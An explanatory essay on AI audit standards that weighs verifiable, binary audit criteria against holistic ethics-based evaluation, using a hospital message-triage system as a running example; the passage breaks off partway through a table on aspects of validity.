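# Verifiable and observable criteria in AI audit standards: can requirements support unambiguous auditor conclusions?

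## How an audit gets from a requirement to an opinion

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against requirements set beforehand. It ends in an opinion, which is the auditor's formal conclusion on whether the system or organisation meets those requirements. Lawmakers have begun to rely on such audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of large online platforms. The word "audit" is also used more broadly. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, applies it to work ranging from comparing a model's inputs and outputs to ethnographic study of the people who govern a system. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, note that people also use it for journalists'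 investigations and companies' checks on themselves.

Researchers disagree about how audit requirements should be written. On one view, every requirement must be reducible to conditions that an auditor can observe or verify, because otherwise two auditors could examine the same system and reach opposite opinions. Lam and colleagues hold this view and call an audit built on it a criterion audit. On the other view, the harms that matter most appear only when someone judges a system as a whole, in the setting where people use it. Diakopoulos gives one reason to take this second view seriously, which is that some effects on society become visible only over a long period, and an audit is poorly placed to catch them. Both sides use terms that come largely from the auditing of company accounts and management systems.

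### From requirement to opinion

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort patients' messages by urgency, and a law obliges the hospital to keep the system under "effective human oversight". That obligation is the requirement. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current international guidance on the subject, a requirement may come from a law, an industry standard, a contract or a company's own policy. It can also be an unstated expectation implied by custom.

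An auditor cannot directly observe whether a hospital's oversight is effective, so the auditor needs criteria derived from the requirement. Each criterion is a condition that the hospital either meets or does not. One criterion might be that the nurse on duty can switch the system off. This is observable because the auditor can watch a nurse do it. Another might be that a nurse opened every message marked urgent within fifteen minutes of its arrival. This concerns thousands of past events that no auditor saw, but it is verifiable because the hospital's log records when each message arrived and when someone opened it.

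Auditing traditions define audit criteria differently. For ISO, they are the set of requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. Lam and colleagues, all affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits, want a narrower definition, in which a criterion is a condition that lets the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from available evidence. Turning a phrase like "effective human oversight" into a rule about fifteen minutes requires a choice, and someone else could have chosen differently.

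To judge whether a law is specific enough for an auditor to use its words directly, ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. If they could, the law is probably too vague to serve as criteria. "Effective human oversight" fails this test because one hospital might accept a nurse's glance at a weekly summary, while another might require a second reading of every message. When a law is too vague, the audited organisation's management writes down how it has applied the law to itself and why, and the auditor's opinion refers to both the law and this explanation. This solves the problem, but it lets the organisation write part of the criteria it is audited against.

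The auditor next gathers evidence, meaning any verifiable information that bears on a criterion, such as logs, staff rotas, interviews and test results. Auditors have limited time and money, so they usually work from samples. The hospital's auditor might draw 400 urgent messages from the year's log. In the process Lam and colleagues describe, the auditor first reads what the company has submitted and forms a preliminary view, then checks whether the documents are true, for instance by examining communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor is then checking measurements the company made. Lam and colleagues also allow the auditor to measure directly, which guards better against rubber-stamping, but they worry that auditors cannot impartially judge the rigour of tests they ran themselves.

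Comparing the evidence with a criterion yields a finding: met or not met. The opinion comes last and rests on all the findings together. (Accountants call it a "conclusion" when the subject is something other than financial statements.)

### Tests, risk assessments and impact assessments

A test produces a measurement. Someone runs the hospital's system on 1,000 old messages and finds that it marked 40 urgent ones as routine. That result is neither a pass nor a failure until a criterion sets how many such errors are too many. ISO treats a test as one way of getting evidence, alongside observation and measurement. Many definitions of an audit also require independence, so when a product team examines its own product, Diakopoulos prefers to call the work an "evaluation" or an "assurance" exercise.

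A risk assessment sets out what could go wrong with a system, how likely it is and how bad it would be. An impact assessment sets out whom the system affects and how. Lam and colleagues distinguish both from audits by their outputs. An audit has to reach a determined outcome so that regulators and the public can act on it, while these assessments have open-ended outputs, such as a ranked list of risks with reasons for the ranking. The hospital's list might include messages written in a second language and nurses who stop reading carefully after a month of accurate sorting, but these entries are not verdicts, and more can always be added.

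Risk assessment and auditing overlap when a law requires a company to assess its risks. An auditor can then check whether the company did the assessment and how well, and must still give the reader an opinion on it.

### How much confidence, and which errors count

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) in 2013, is the main international standard for opinions on matters other than past financial results. It describes evidence as ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive", so an auditor cannot promise certainty and instead undertakes to give one of two degrees of confidence.

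Reasonable assurance is the higher level of assurance. The auditor reduces the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level and states the opinion positively, as in "in our opinion the hospital complied, in all material respects, with the law." For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a greater risk, does less work and words the opinion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the hospital did not comply." At the hospital, limited assurance might involve interviewing the head nurse and looking at monthly average response times. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also examine the controls over the log and test whether they work. IAASB requires every limited-assurance report to state that its assurance is substantially lower, and a lack of evidence for reasonable assurance is not an acceptable reason to switch to limited assurance. *Frontier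 AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, sets out a different scale, which it calls "AI Assurance Levels".

The phrase "in all material respects" limits the opinion to material errors, meaning those that could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions that intended readers make based on the report. Suppose nurses opened three of the 400 sampled messages a minute late. Read literally, the hospital has broken a rule about every urgent message, but few patients or regulators would decide anything differently if they knew. Three messages left overnight could change their decisions. Besides the size of an error, the auditor considers how many people it affects, how serious the consequences of breaking the law are, and whether someone acted on purpose. Small errors can add up to a material one. The threshold is the same at both levels of assurance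 because it depends on what readers need to know, not on how hard the auditor looked.

Materiality requires judgement even when every finding is clear. IAASB gives the example of an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law but broke the tenth. It leaves whether the organisation complied with the law as a whole to the auditor's professional judgement, which takes into account the importance of the broken provision and its relation to the other nine. Lam and colleagues rule out this overall judgement by defining a system as compliant only if it satisfies all the criteria jointly. They still expect auditors to judge what is material when weighing the evidence for each criterion.

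### The four opinions

Financial auditors choose among four opinions. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish accounting regulator's newly revised version of an international standard, governs the three that depart from a clean result, and ISAE 3000 applies the same scheme to other subjects. The choice depends on whether the auditor found a material error or merely lacked the evidence to rule one out, and on whether the effects are "pervasive". Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, affect a substantial proportion of the whole, or concern something fundamental to the reader's understanding. In the table, the hospital runs twelve clinics and has published a statement that it complied with the oversight law.

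| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence suffices and reveals no material error | Nurses opened three of 400 sampled messages a minute late; the auditor reports compliance in all material respects |
| Qualified | There is a material error, or a material gap in the evidence, but its effects are not pervasive | One clinic left urgent messages for hours throughout August; the auditor reports compliance "except for" that clinic |
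| Adverse | The evidence suffices and reveals errors that are material and pervasive | At ten of the twelve clinics no nurse ever checked the urgent queue; the auditor reports that the hospital did not comply |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and the possible effects are material and pervasive | The system's supplier refuses to release the logs and no other record exists; the auditor gives no opinion |

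A disclaimer means that the auditor could not reach a conclusion, so it is not a mild form of failure. When the audited organisation's management restricts access to evidence, IAASA requires the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction, to inform the board if management refuses, and to try to get the evidence another way. If the auditor still cannot get it and the possible effects of the missing evidence are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where possible, and otherwise issue a disclaimer.

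Two further rules in the Irish standard are relevant to AI systems because the parts of such systems affect one another. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion on the accounts as a whole may not also give a clean opinion on one item within them, in the same report and under the same accounting framework, because the two would contradict each other. And in extremely rare cases an auditor must disclaim an opinion despite having enough evidence about each separate uncertainty, because the uncertainties might interact and their combined effect makes it impossible to form one. So even in financial auditing, where the rules are long settled, sound evidence on every part does not always support an opinion on the whole. Under ISAE 3000, which covers other subjects, the auditor may give separate opinions on separate aspects, at different levels of assurance if needed, but a reader interested in the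 whole system must then combine those opinions without the auditor's help.

### What makes a criterion suitable

Before taking on work under ISAE 3000, an auditor must establish that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria that come from a law or from a recognised expert body with a transparent procedure are presumed suitable unless something indicates otherwise.

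Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended readers make decisions. Complete criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. The fifteen-minute rule, taken alone, is incomplete because it covers only messages that the system marked urgent, and the patient in most danger may be one whose message it marked routine. Reliable criteria allow different auditors, in similar circumstances, to measure or evaluate the same thing with reasonable consistency. Neutral criteria are free from bias, which a hospital would introduce if it counted only the hours when every post was filled. Understandable criteria produce information that the intended readers can follow. IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations and judgements of an individual's experiences do not qualify.

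These characteristics can conflict, and IAASB leaves their relative importance to the auditor's professional judgement. *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), illustrates a conflict between relevance and reliability with two reporting duties. One requires a company to describe its principal risks, with no indication of which risks to include or how to evaluate them. The other requires it to report the hours its employees spent on training, with detailed instructions on who is an employee, what counts as training and how to calculate the total. In the hospital's case, patients would learn far more from an honest account of the sorting system's principal risks than from a total of training hours. But two auditors could approve quite different lists of risks, while they would calculate the same number of hours. Fixing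 the list of risks in advance would make the auditors agree, but it would leave out any risk that the drafters had not foreseen.

XRB describes a middle course, in which the company sets up a process to identify its principal risks and the auditor considers that process when judging the criteria. It also warns that open-ended frameworks give management considerable room for bias in choosing what to report.

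### Reliability and validity

Reliability here means the degree to which different auditors, given the same evidence, reach the same conclusion. This is close to IAASB's sense of the word and narrower than the everyday one, in which a reliable audit is one that people can trust. ISO likewise wants auditors who work independently of one another to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Validity is the degree to which meeting a criterion shows what the criterion is meant to show.

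Suppose a school wants to know how fit its pupils are. Two teachers could measure every pupil's height and agree to the centimetre, but these highly reliable measurements would be nearly worthless as a measure of fitness. If the teachers instead watched a football match and rated each pupil's fitness out of ten, they would be assessing the right thing, but their scores would differ. A timed run is fairly reliable and fairly relevant to fitness, though it would underrate a strong swimmer with a sprained ankle.

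In an ICAEW example closer to auditing, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. Auditors could count either without much disagreement, but the two measures could still support opposite conclusions about the same shop, because unhappy customers will keep buying if they have nowhere else to go.

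At the hospital, a nurse who opens each urgent message within a minute and closes it unread satisfies the fifteen-minute rule. Every auditor who checks the log will agree on that finding, but it does not show that anyone oversaw the system. Agreement among auditors therefore does not prove validity. Disagreement does count against validity, because if two auditors with the same file reach opposite findings on the same criterion, at least one of them is wrong, and a reader who sees only one report cannot tell whether it is correct. Comparing several auditors' answers on the same file is enough to test reliability, but testing validity requires evidence from outside the file, such as what happened to the patients whose messages the system had marked as routine.

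## The case for observable criteria and definite conclusions

Lam and colleagues want criteria with definite answers because laws increasingly demand AI audits but rarely explain how to carry one out. In their view, this leaves auditors to devise their own methods, so the quality of their work varies. Without standard practices, auditors may also face liability for false assurance. They propose the criterion audit, in which an independent outsider evaluates a system against set criteria to determine whether it meets the requirements of a law or other "normative framework".

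The proposal sets four conditions. The criteria must be standardised and public. The audit must aim only at compliance or assurance against the chosen framework. Auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, and they must publish at least part of their results. An auditor counts as independent if it has no contract with the audited company or, where the company pays the fee, if rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest.

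The authors' employer, BABL AI, has used the framework for New York audits since 2022, and the authors disclose that the company would benefit commercially if audits were widely adopted. This is a reason to be careful with their claims about cost and efficiency. It matters less to the definition itself, and some of the paper's harshest remarks are about the market the company sells in.

### The definition, clause by clause

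Lam and colleagues define audit criteria as "verifiable or observable conditions that must be jointly satisfied" before a system counts as compliant. Each criterion must let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion using evidence they can obtain within the audit.

Requiring criteria to be "verifiable or observable" excludes matters that nobody can check, such as whether a hospital's managers sincerely care about the patients whose messages their AI system sorts. It still allows criteria about a company's reasons. For example, one sub-criterion that Lam and colleagues wrote for New York's hiring law requires the company to show why its dataset is appropriate for the analysis. An auditor can easily verify that a justification exists, but judging whether it is good takes expertise. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this, calling critical judgement a fundamental feature of the method.

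"Jointly satisfied" means that a system fails if it misses one criterion. The hospital cannot make up for slow responses with excellent staff training, or hide a serious gap in an average. But small auditor errors add up. Suppose a system meets all fourteen criteria in an audit, the number in the New York set. If an auditor wrongly marks a met criterion as unmet 2% of the time, independently for each criterion, the chance that the system passes is 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%. Two such auditors working separately would reach the same overall result only about 63% of the time (both pass it, 57%; both fail it, 6%). At an error rate of 0.2%, they would agree about 95% of the time. Real errors are seldom independent, since one misread document can affect several findings, and this reduces the effect. Still, anyone who wants a system to meet every criterion has good reason to want each criterion to be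 clear.

The unambiguous opinion attaches to the individual criterion. Once the auditor has a finding on each, the overall result follows by logic.

The last clause, on obtainable evidence, keeps auditors from giving opinions on things they cannot check. A two-month audit, for example, cannot include a criterion on whether the sorting system worsens patients' health over ten years. But the audit's scope then depends partly on which records are available, and harms that leave no record are excluded. Drafters can partly fix this by adding a criterion that requires the company to keep the missing records from now on.

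### Three senses of "unambiguous"

The definition does not explain "unambiguous", which can mean at least three things. It can mean certainty, where the auditor has no doubt about the finding; agreement, where a second auditor with the same evidence would have to agree with it; or clarity, where the reader of the report can tell exactly what the auditor found. An opinion can have any one of these without the other two, as the hospital case shows.

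An auditor can be certain of a conclusion that another auditor would dispute and that readers would find unclear. For example, an auditor might read that nurses glance at a weekly summary of the system's decisions, have no doubt that this is effective human oversight, and report only that "the hospital meets the oversight requirement". Another auditor would be just as sure that a weekly glance is not oversight at all. Readers never learn about the weekly summary, so they cannot tell what the conclusion is based on.

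Now suppose the message log is damaged, and two auditors from the same firm each think it slightly more likely than not that nurses met the fifteen-minute rule. The firm has an unpublished policy of recording doubtful cases as "not met". Both auditors record "not met", so they agree, though neither is certain. A reader who does not know the policy will probably conclude that the nurses were slow.

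Finally, an auditor reports that nurses opened 371 of 400 sampled messages within fifteen minutes and that the August records are missing. The auditor concludes, with some hesitation, that this falls short of "prompt" attention. The reader knows exactly what the auditor found and how, but the auditor had doubts about the conclusion, and a colleague might well have called 371 out of 400 prompt.

ICAEW's professional guidance already separates two of these senses, listing reliability, which concerns agreement, apart from understandability, which concerns clarity. The choice between reasonable and limited assurance determines how certain the auditor must be. When the log is complete, a rule like the fifteen-minute one satisfies all three senses at once, which may be why the differences are easy to miss.

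Read literally, Lam and colleagues' definition concerns the auditor's own opinion, so of the three senses it is closest to certainty. But several of the benefits they expect from it depend on the other two. Comparing audits requires agreement between auditors, and public accountability requires conclusions that are clear to readers. A criterion that leaves one auditor in no doubt will not necessarily lead other auditors to agree or make the conclusion clear to readers.

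### The audit in five stages

A criterion audit begins with target scoping. Through a questionnaire or interviews, the auditor learns how the hospital's system works, who uses it and whether the hospital has tested it. In practice, auditors may screen clients before this step. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes questions that the firm asks prospective clients to see whether they have done enough testing to qualify. The firm gives guidance to those that have not. Companies that would have failed can therefore fix their problems, or give up, before the audit starts. This may improve the tools, but a high pass rate among completed audits would then be weak evidence about the tools on the market as a whole.

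Next, the hospital submits documents for each criterion, including its own test results, and the auditor forms an initial opinion. If there are gaps, the auditor asks for more documents or interviews staff or outside parties.

The auditor then verifies the evidence, using checks that depend on the kind of evidence and its importance. Some documents, such as database queries and recordings, may already contain what the auditor needs to verify them. At the end of this stage, the auditor finalizes the opinion on each criterion.

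The fourth stage is the public report. Lam and colleagues want it to contain at least the finding on every criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. It can also describe what was out of scope, the auditor's independence, the level of assurance and the work the auditor did. The company may read a draft, but only to point out factual errors or omissions that materially affect the report. This stage adds the most clarity, because a reader who disagrees with the overall result can see which finding produced it.

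The last element of the definition is a certificate that the system passed or failed, but in practice BABL AI gives three results: "Pass", "Minor Remediations" and "Fail". If a system must meet every criterion, one that still needs remediation has not yet complied, however minor the work. "Minor Remediations" may be a useful result for the company, but a reader needs to know which criterion is unmet. Lam and colleagues themselves warn that even a simple pass or fail may be hard to interpret while the industry has not agreed on what it means.

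### Testing the system or checking the company's tests

In the stages above, the company does the testing, an approach that Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. The auditor evaluates the quality of the company's procedures, policies and institutions along with its results. In a direct assessment, the auditor assesses the system's risks by testing it, with full or mediated access to the model, or by speaking to the people it affects. Auditors can also combine the two approaches. The distinction loosely follows one in financial auditing between "attestation" and "direct" engagements.

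Direct testing and indirect verification lead to different criteria. An auditor with direct access to the hospital's system could test a criterion such as "the system marks no more than 1% of urgent messages as routine". Under indirect verification, the natural criterion is "the hospital has measured how often the system marks urgent messages as routine, and can justify its method". Both are verifiable, but the second concerns the hospital's conduct, so a hospital could meet it with a careful measurement that shows a very high error rate. To prevent this, the drafter must add a limit on the error rate.

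Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification partly because it is more efficient. An organisation may rely on dozens or hundreds of algorithms, and an external auditor can build on the internal audit team's records. BABL AI adds that its auditors need detailed and verifiable documentation but no integration into the client's technical workflow. Lam and colleagues also want to protect auditors' independence, which is weakened if auditors judge their own tests.

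The argument from independence is the weaker of the two. Auditors may be biased toward their own methods, but a company has a much larger stake in the result. It can run ten tests and submit the best one, and the auditor will not know about the other nine without asking for them. BABL AI acknowledges that "companies can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" in ways it cannot detect. A second auditor could review a direct assessment, which would restore independence at some cost. A cheaper compromise would be for the auditor to accept most of the hospital's results and rerun a few tests on messages that the hospital did not choose.

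### Allied rules from standards bodies

The preference for checkable conditions is much older than AI auditing. The ISO/IEC Directives are the shared drafting rules of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together publish most international technical standards for computing. They define a requirement as an expression that conveys "objectively verifiable criteria" and allows no deviation by anyone claiming to conform to the document. A requirement in this sense is close to what an auditor would call a criterion. Drafters use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

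The rule excludes wording that only its drafter could apply, but it does not guarantee that a requirement will matter. "The hospital shall document its risk assessment" is objectively verifiable, because the document either exists or does not. "The hospital shall assess its risks well" is closer to what a patient wants but much harder to verify. Drafters under this rule will often find it easier to write requirements about documents and procedures than about results. AI audit criteria also do not always meet the rule. One sub-criterion that Lam and colleagues wrote for New York requires the company to assess its risks "in a sufficiently rigorous manner", and two competent auditors could easily disagree about what that means.

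ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation founded in 2016, goes further than the Directives and wants every criterion to be binary, so that a company either complies or does not. It drafts criteria for laws such as the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, with contributions from more than 1,500 people, and it trains and certifies auditors. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) presents binary criteria as a way to recreate for AI the public trust and comparability that financial audits provide. According to ForHumanity's programme page, *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, no auditor may certify a company as partially compliant. BABL AI's auditors hold ForHumanity's certificate for New York audits, so the two organisations' agreement on these points is not independent.

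The manual shows that a binary answer can leave much unsettled. A "shall" criterion needs "sufficient satisfaction", and certifying bodies determine compliance "in their sole discretion". A company can comply with a "should" criterion either by following the recommendation or by documenting that it has accepted the risk of not following it and why. If ForHumanity recommended that the hospital have a second nurse reread routine messages, a hospital that declined and wrote down its reasons would comply just as fully as one that agreed. For a "may" criterion, the company documents its choice with the pros and cons. The yes-or-no answer for "should" and "may" criteria therefore depends largely on whether the company has recorded its thinking.

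The certification report also records some differences of degree. A company without the ethics or risk committee that ForHumanity asks for may assign the duties to one senior officer. It can still earn certification, but the report should note that this arrangement is riskier and less mature, which a reader would not learn from the certificate alone.

### What the EU asked for

European lawmakers have adopted part of this approach in the AI Act. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as human oversight and accuracy, and relies on technical standards to make them specific. Once the European Commission cites one of these "harmonised" standards in the EU's Official Journal, systems that conform to it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The wording of the standards will therefore determine much of what a company has to prove.

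The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas. Its general requirements call for "objectively verifiable criteria", testing procedures and workable methods for assessing compliance, but only "where applicable". The Commission therefore treats verifiable criteria as the expected form without requiring them everywhere.

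The instructions on particular topics are equally flexible. For accuracy, the standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics, in view of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission sets no threshold itself and asks for specific metrics and levels only for certain systems and "where justified". For human oversight, it asks for specifications that comprehensively cover the relevant article of the Act. It also asks the standards to account for how the Act's requirements depend on one another, which is hard to do with a list of separate conditions.

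The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, explains the difficulty in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief written shortly after the Act's adoption. The brief calls for clear and explicit criteria and precise descriptions of the methods that make a system trustworthy in a verifiable way. It also acknowledges that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds or oversight measures for every system, and recommends that they instead specify how a provider must choose and test such measures. An auditor could then verify that the hospital followed the prescribed steps in choosing its fifteen-minute limit, even though the standard would not specify the limit itself.

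Precise criteria spare auditors some arguments about what a law means, but those who draft the criteria must have those arguments first. Writing such standards has been slow. The 2025 request replaced one from 2023 after CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, and it set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. The JRC attributes earlier delays partly to the difficulty of agreeing on what new standards should cover. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* concerns a complaint by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory about how the Commission oversees the standards bodies.

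### The argument, step by step

Lam and colleagues, ForHumanity and BABL AI each give several reasons for auditing against definite criteria. Put together in their strongest form, they make this argument:

1. Readers can compare audits only if auditors apply the same criteria and would reach the same findings on the same evidence.
2. Outsiders can scrutinise an audit only if they can see each criterion and the auditor's finding on it.
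3. A court or regulator can hold an auditor liable for a false opinion only if it can establish that the opinion was false.
4. Companies will look for lenient auditors, and auditors have less room for leniency when criteria leave less to interpretation.
5. Public criteria that an auditor can observe or verify, and that a system must meet jointly, serve these purposes better than open-ended requirements do.
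6. Lawmakers and standards bodies should therefore turn audit requirements into such criteria.

The premise about comparison is sound, but it is a better argument for shared measuring rules than for binary answers. Two hospitals might get identical passes on a criterion that requires them to measure their system's errors, even though one counts messages about chest pain as urgent and the other counts only those about cardiac arrest. If both had to use the same definition of an urgent message, the same period and the same sampling method, readers could compare their error rates directly and learn more than they would from two passes.

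The best argument for observable criteria and definite conclusions is that they support public scrutiny. Lam and colleagues borrow the idea of a "regress of mistrust" from the accounting scholar Michael Power. If an auditor's procedures are hidden, people who distrusted the company must now trust the auditor instead, and someone will soon want the auditor audited too. Publishing the criteria and findings interrupts this regress by letting outsiders object to a particular rule, although they still can't check whether the auditor applied it correctly, because the evidence usually stays private. Publication also helps companies prepare for the test. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a company could reverse-engineer their New York criteria to game an audit, though they see no immediate cause for concern.

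Advocates disagree about the role of liability. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a healthy tension in which an auditor who is liable for certifying unearned compliance can in effect respond to the company's claims with "prove it". BABL AI, by contrast, lists reduced liability for auditors among the advantages of its criteria. Both can be right because a definite criterion makes a false finding easier to prove and also limits what the auditor is responsible for. An auditor who certifies the fifteen-minute rule from a log that shows hour-long delays is exposed to liability. An auditor who checks the log honestly faces little risk of liability if a patient is harmed because the system marked an urgent message as routine, since no criterion covered that message.

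Sources also disagree about what auditors do with vague criteria. ForHumanity expects them to presume non-compliance to be safe. Lam and colleagues fear that auditors will instead make audits easy to pass in order to win clients, who can choose an auditor they think likely to give a favourable opinion ("opinion shopping"). Vagueness should probably make auditors strict where courts punish false certificates, but lenient where nobody sues and the client pays. Lam and colleagues report that little or nothing currently prevents such leniency in AI auditing.

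Definite criteria reduce leniency only if auditors cannot choose them. BABL AI developed its own set for New York, with conditions on governance and risk assessment that the law does not spell out. A competitor could write a shorter set, equally observable and public, and offer it to the same clients at a lower price. The fourth premise therefore depends on Lam and colleagues' condition that criteria be standardised, which no single firm can satisfy. Even with common criteria, auditors could compete by verifying less of the evidence.

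The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which assumes that drafters can turn a requirement into observable or verifiable conditions and still preserve its purpose. Lam and colleagues warn that legal requirements with too broad a scope may leave an audit without the force to change anything, and that overly restrictive ones may reduce it to a checklist that misses the law's purpose. A requirement to keep logs loses little when it is converted this way. But for "effective human oversight", a drafter can specify a switch, a response time and a training course, and a hospital could meet all three while its nurses approve whatever the system recommends.

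## The case for judging the system as a whole

If a hospital's nurses approve whatever its sorting system recommends, the fault may lie in how the software, the workload and the nurses' habits combine, rather than in any single part. An auditor is unlikely to find such a fault without examining all of them together. A holistic evaluation does this by weighing many considerations about a system in its setting. Its supporters argue that fixed criteria miss such faults. Some critics of auditing go further and argue that criteria change organisations for the worse.

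### Ethics-based auditing

Mökander and Floridi (2021), of the Oxford Internet Institute, define ethics-based auditing in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* as a structured process in which an auditor assesses whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The principles can be the organisation's own, and they concern what it ought to do beyond what the law requires. An ethics-based audit therefore does not compete directly with a legal compliance audit, but the reasons for auditing this way apply equally to a law that requires something as broad as "effective human oversight".

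Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, treat an AI system as part of a "sociotechnical" system that includes the software, its data, the people who use it and the setting they work in. They warn against the "fallacy of the broken part", the habit of looking for a faulty component whenever something malfunctions. They argue that most serious errors come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. Suppose designers told the hospital's system to rank messages by how alarming the patient's words are. The software would rank a stoical patient having a heart attack near the bottom, even though it was working as designed. An auditor who only checks the system against criteria derived from that requirement would pass it.

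Mökander and colleagues therefore want auditors to review the code, ask why the organisation automated the decision, and study the effects on people. They want audits to be "dialectic", meaning that the auditor and the system's owners work out the right questions together, and continuous, because a system that adapts to new data may behave differently after the test. *Auditing of AI* (2024), an overview of the field, describes another holistic method, Z-Inspection, which assesses a system's trustworthiness at different stages of its life.

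Judging the system as a whole does not rule out verifiable criteria. Mökander and colleagues hold that an audit is meaningful only insofar as it lets an organisation verify claims about its systems, and that the industry lacks tools for turning principles into verifiable criteria. Continuous auditing in particular needs conditions that a machine can check, because under one definition reported in *Auditing of AI*, software audits a system automatically and almost in real time. Such software could check every minute whether an urgent message had waited too long, but it could check whether oversight was effective only if someone had first decided what to measure.

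The point about flawed requirements is harder to answer. A drafter can add a criterion that the hospital has reviewed its requirements for mistakes, but an auditor must then judge whether the review was adequate, which requires the same broad judgment the criterion was supposed to replace. Lam and colleagues partly accept this. They included governance and risk assessment in their New York criteria because they thought a purely mathematical test of bias was not enough.

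### Open questions at AstraZeneca

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca underwent an ethics-based audit in late 2021. It had published five principles, including that its AI should be fair and explainable, and it hired an outside firm to examine its governance and a selection of projects. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi followed the company for twelve months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

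The auditors asked managers and developers open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system is fair, and followed up on the answers. They did not use yes-or-no checklists, which would have settled the assumptions behind words like "fairness" before the auditors arrived. According to Mökander and Floridi, the most fruitful moments came when in-house experts and auditors discussed different ways of measuring a model's properties, because this challenged those assumptions.

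The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, although it included no technical tests of any model. One employee said they could not see what questions about assumptions and documentation had to do with AI. The auditors relied on the business to choose projects for close examination because the company had no complete inventory of its AI systems. Staff had tried and failed to get the training data for one system that involved an outside partner.

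Mökander and Floridi concede that an audit of processes alone cannot produce verifiable claims about a system's effects over time. The concession matters because a holistic evaluation is supposed to capture the system's effects in its real setting. An auditor who asks very broad questions can still learn less about the system than a narrow technical test would show.

Outsiders would also find it hard to use the results. The audit was for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers, and Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main purpose of metrics in such work is to prompt deliberation, not to decide whether a system is ethical. Two auditors whose conversations go differently will ask different follow-up questions, so a reader cannot compare their conclusions. There is also no stated rule that a company could cite to dispute a conclusion or that a regulator could enforce. Even inside AstraZeneca, research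 staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of financial and contractual risks. Mökander and Floridi suggest harmonised procedures for checking legal compliance and locally adapted ones for open-ended questions about risk. Under that division, auditors would use open questions to find problems, not to settle whether a system complies with the law.

A collaborative auditor may also be too easy on the client. Mökander and colleagues recognise this danger and propose that auditors and system owners both lose their licences when a system fails. But somebody would have to define failure, and a company would want to know the definition before the audit began.

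### Criteria as proxies

A deeper objection to observable criteria comes from measurement theory in the social sciences. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes constructs, which are abstractions such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and fairness that nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer them from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Safety and effective oversight are also constructs, so any criterion for either is a proxy, and someone has to defend the claim that meeting it demonstrates safety or effective oversight.

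Even height, which seems observable, can't be measured without choices about shoes, hair and whether standing height matters for someone who uses a wheelchair. Once those choices are settled, each measurement equals the true height plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. If they lean one way, as when men on dating sites overstate their height, taking more measurements does not correct the bias. Similarly, a hospital auditor who samples 4,000 messages instead of 400 gets a better estimate of response times, but still can't tell from the larger sample whether response times are a good measure of oversight.

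An exact and easily checked figure can be wrong for its purpose. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated monthly income by adding up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefits as a result. Auditors who added up the deposits would all have agreed on the £2,000 figure.

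In American health care, many systems that select patients for extra care use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their past costs were lower. In one such system Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A criterion requiring accurate cost predictions would not have exposed this problem, because the system could predict costs accurately and still underestimate Black patients' needs.

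Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. The table applies them to the hospital's fifteen-minute rule.

| Aspect of validity | General question | Question about the fifteen-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Do the fastest clinics seem well supervised to people who know them? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Does opening a message amount to reading and judging it? |
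| Convergent | Do the results agree with established measures of the same thing? | Do fast clinics also do well when senior nurses reread a sample? |
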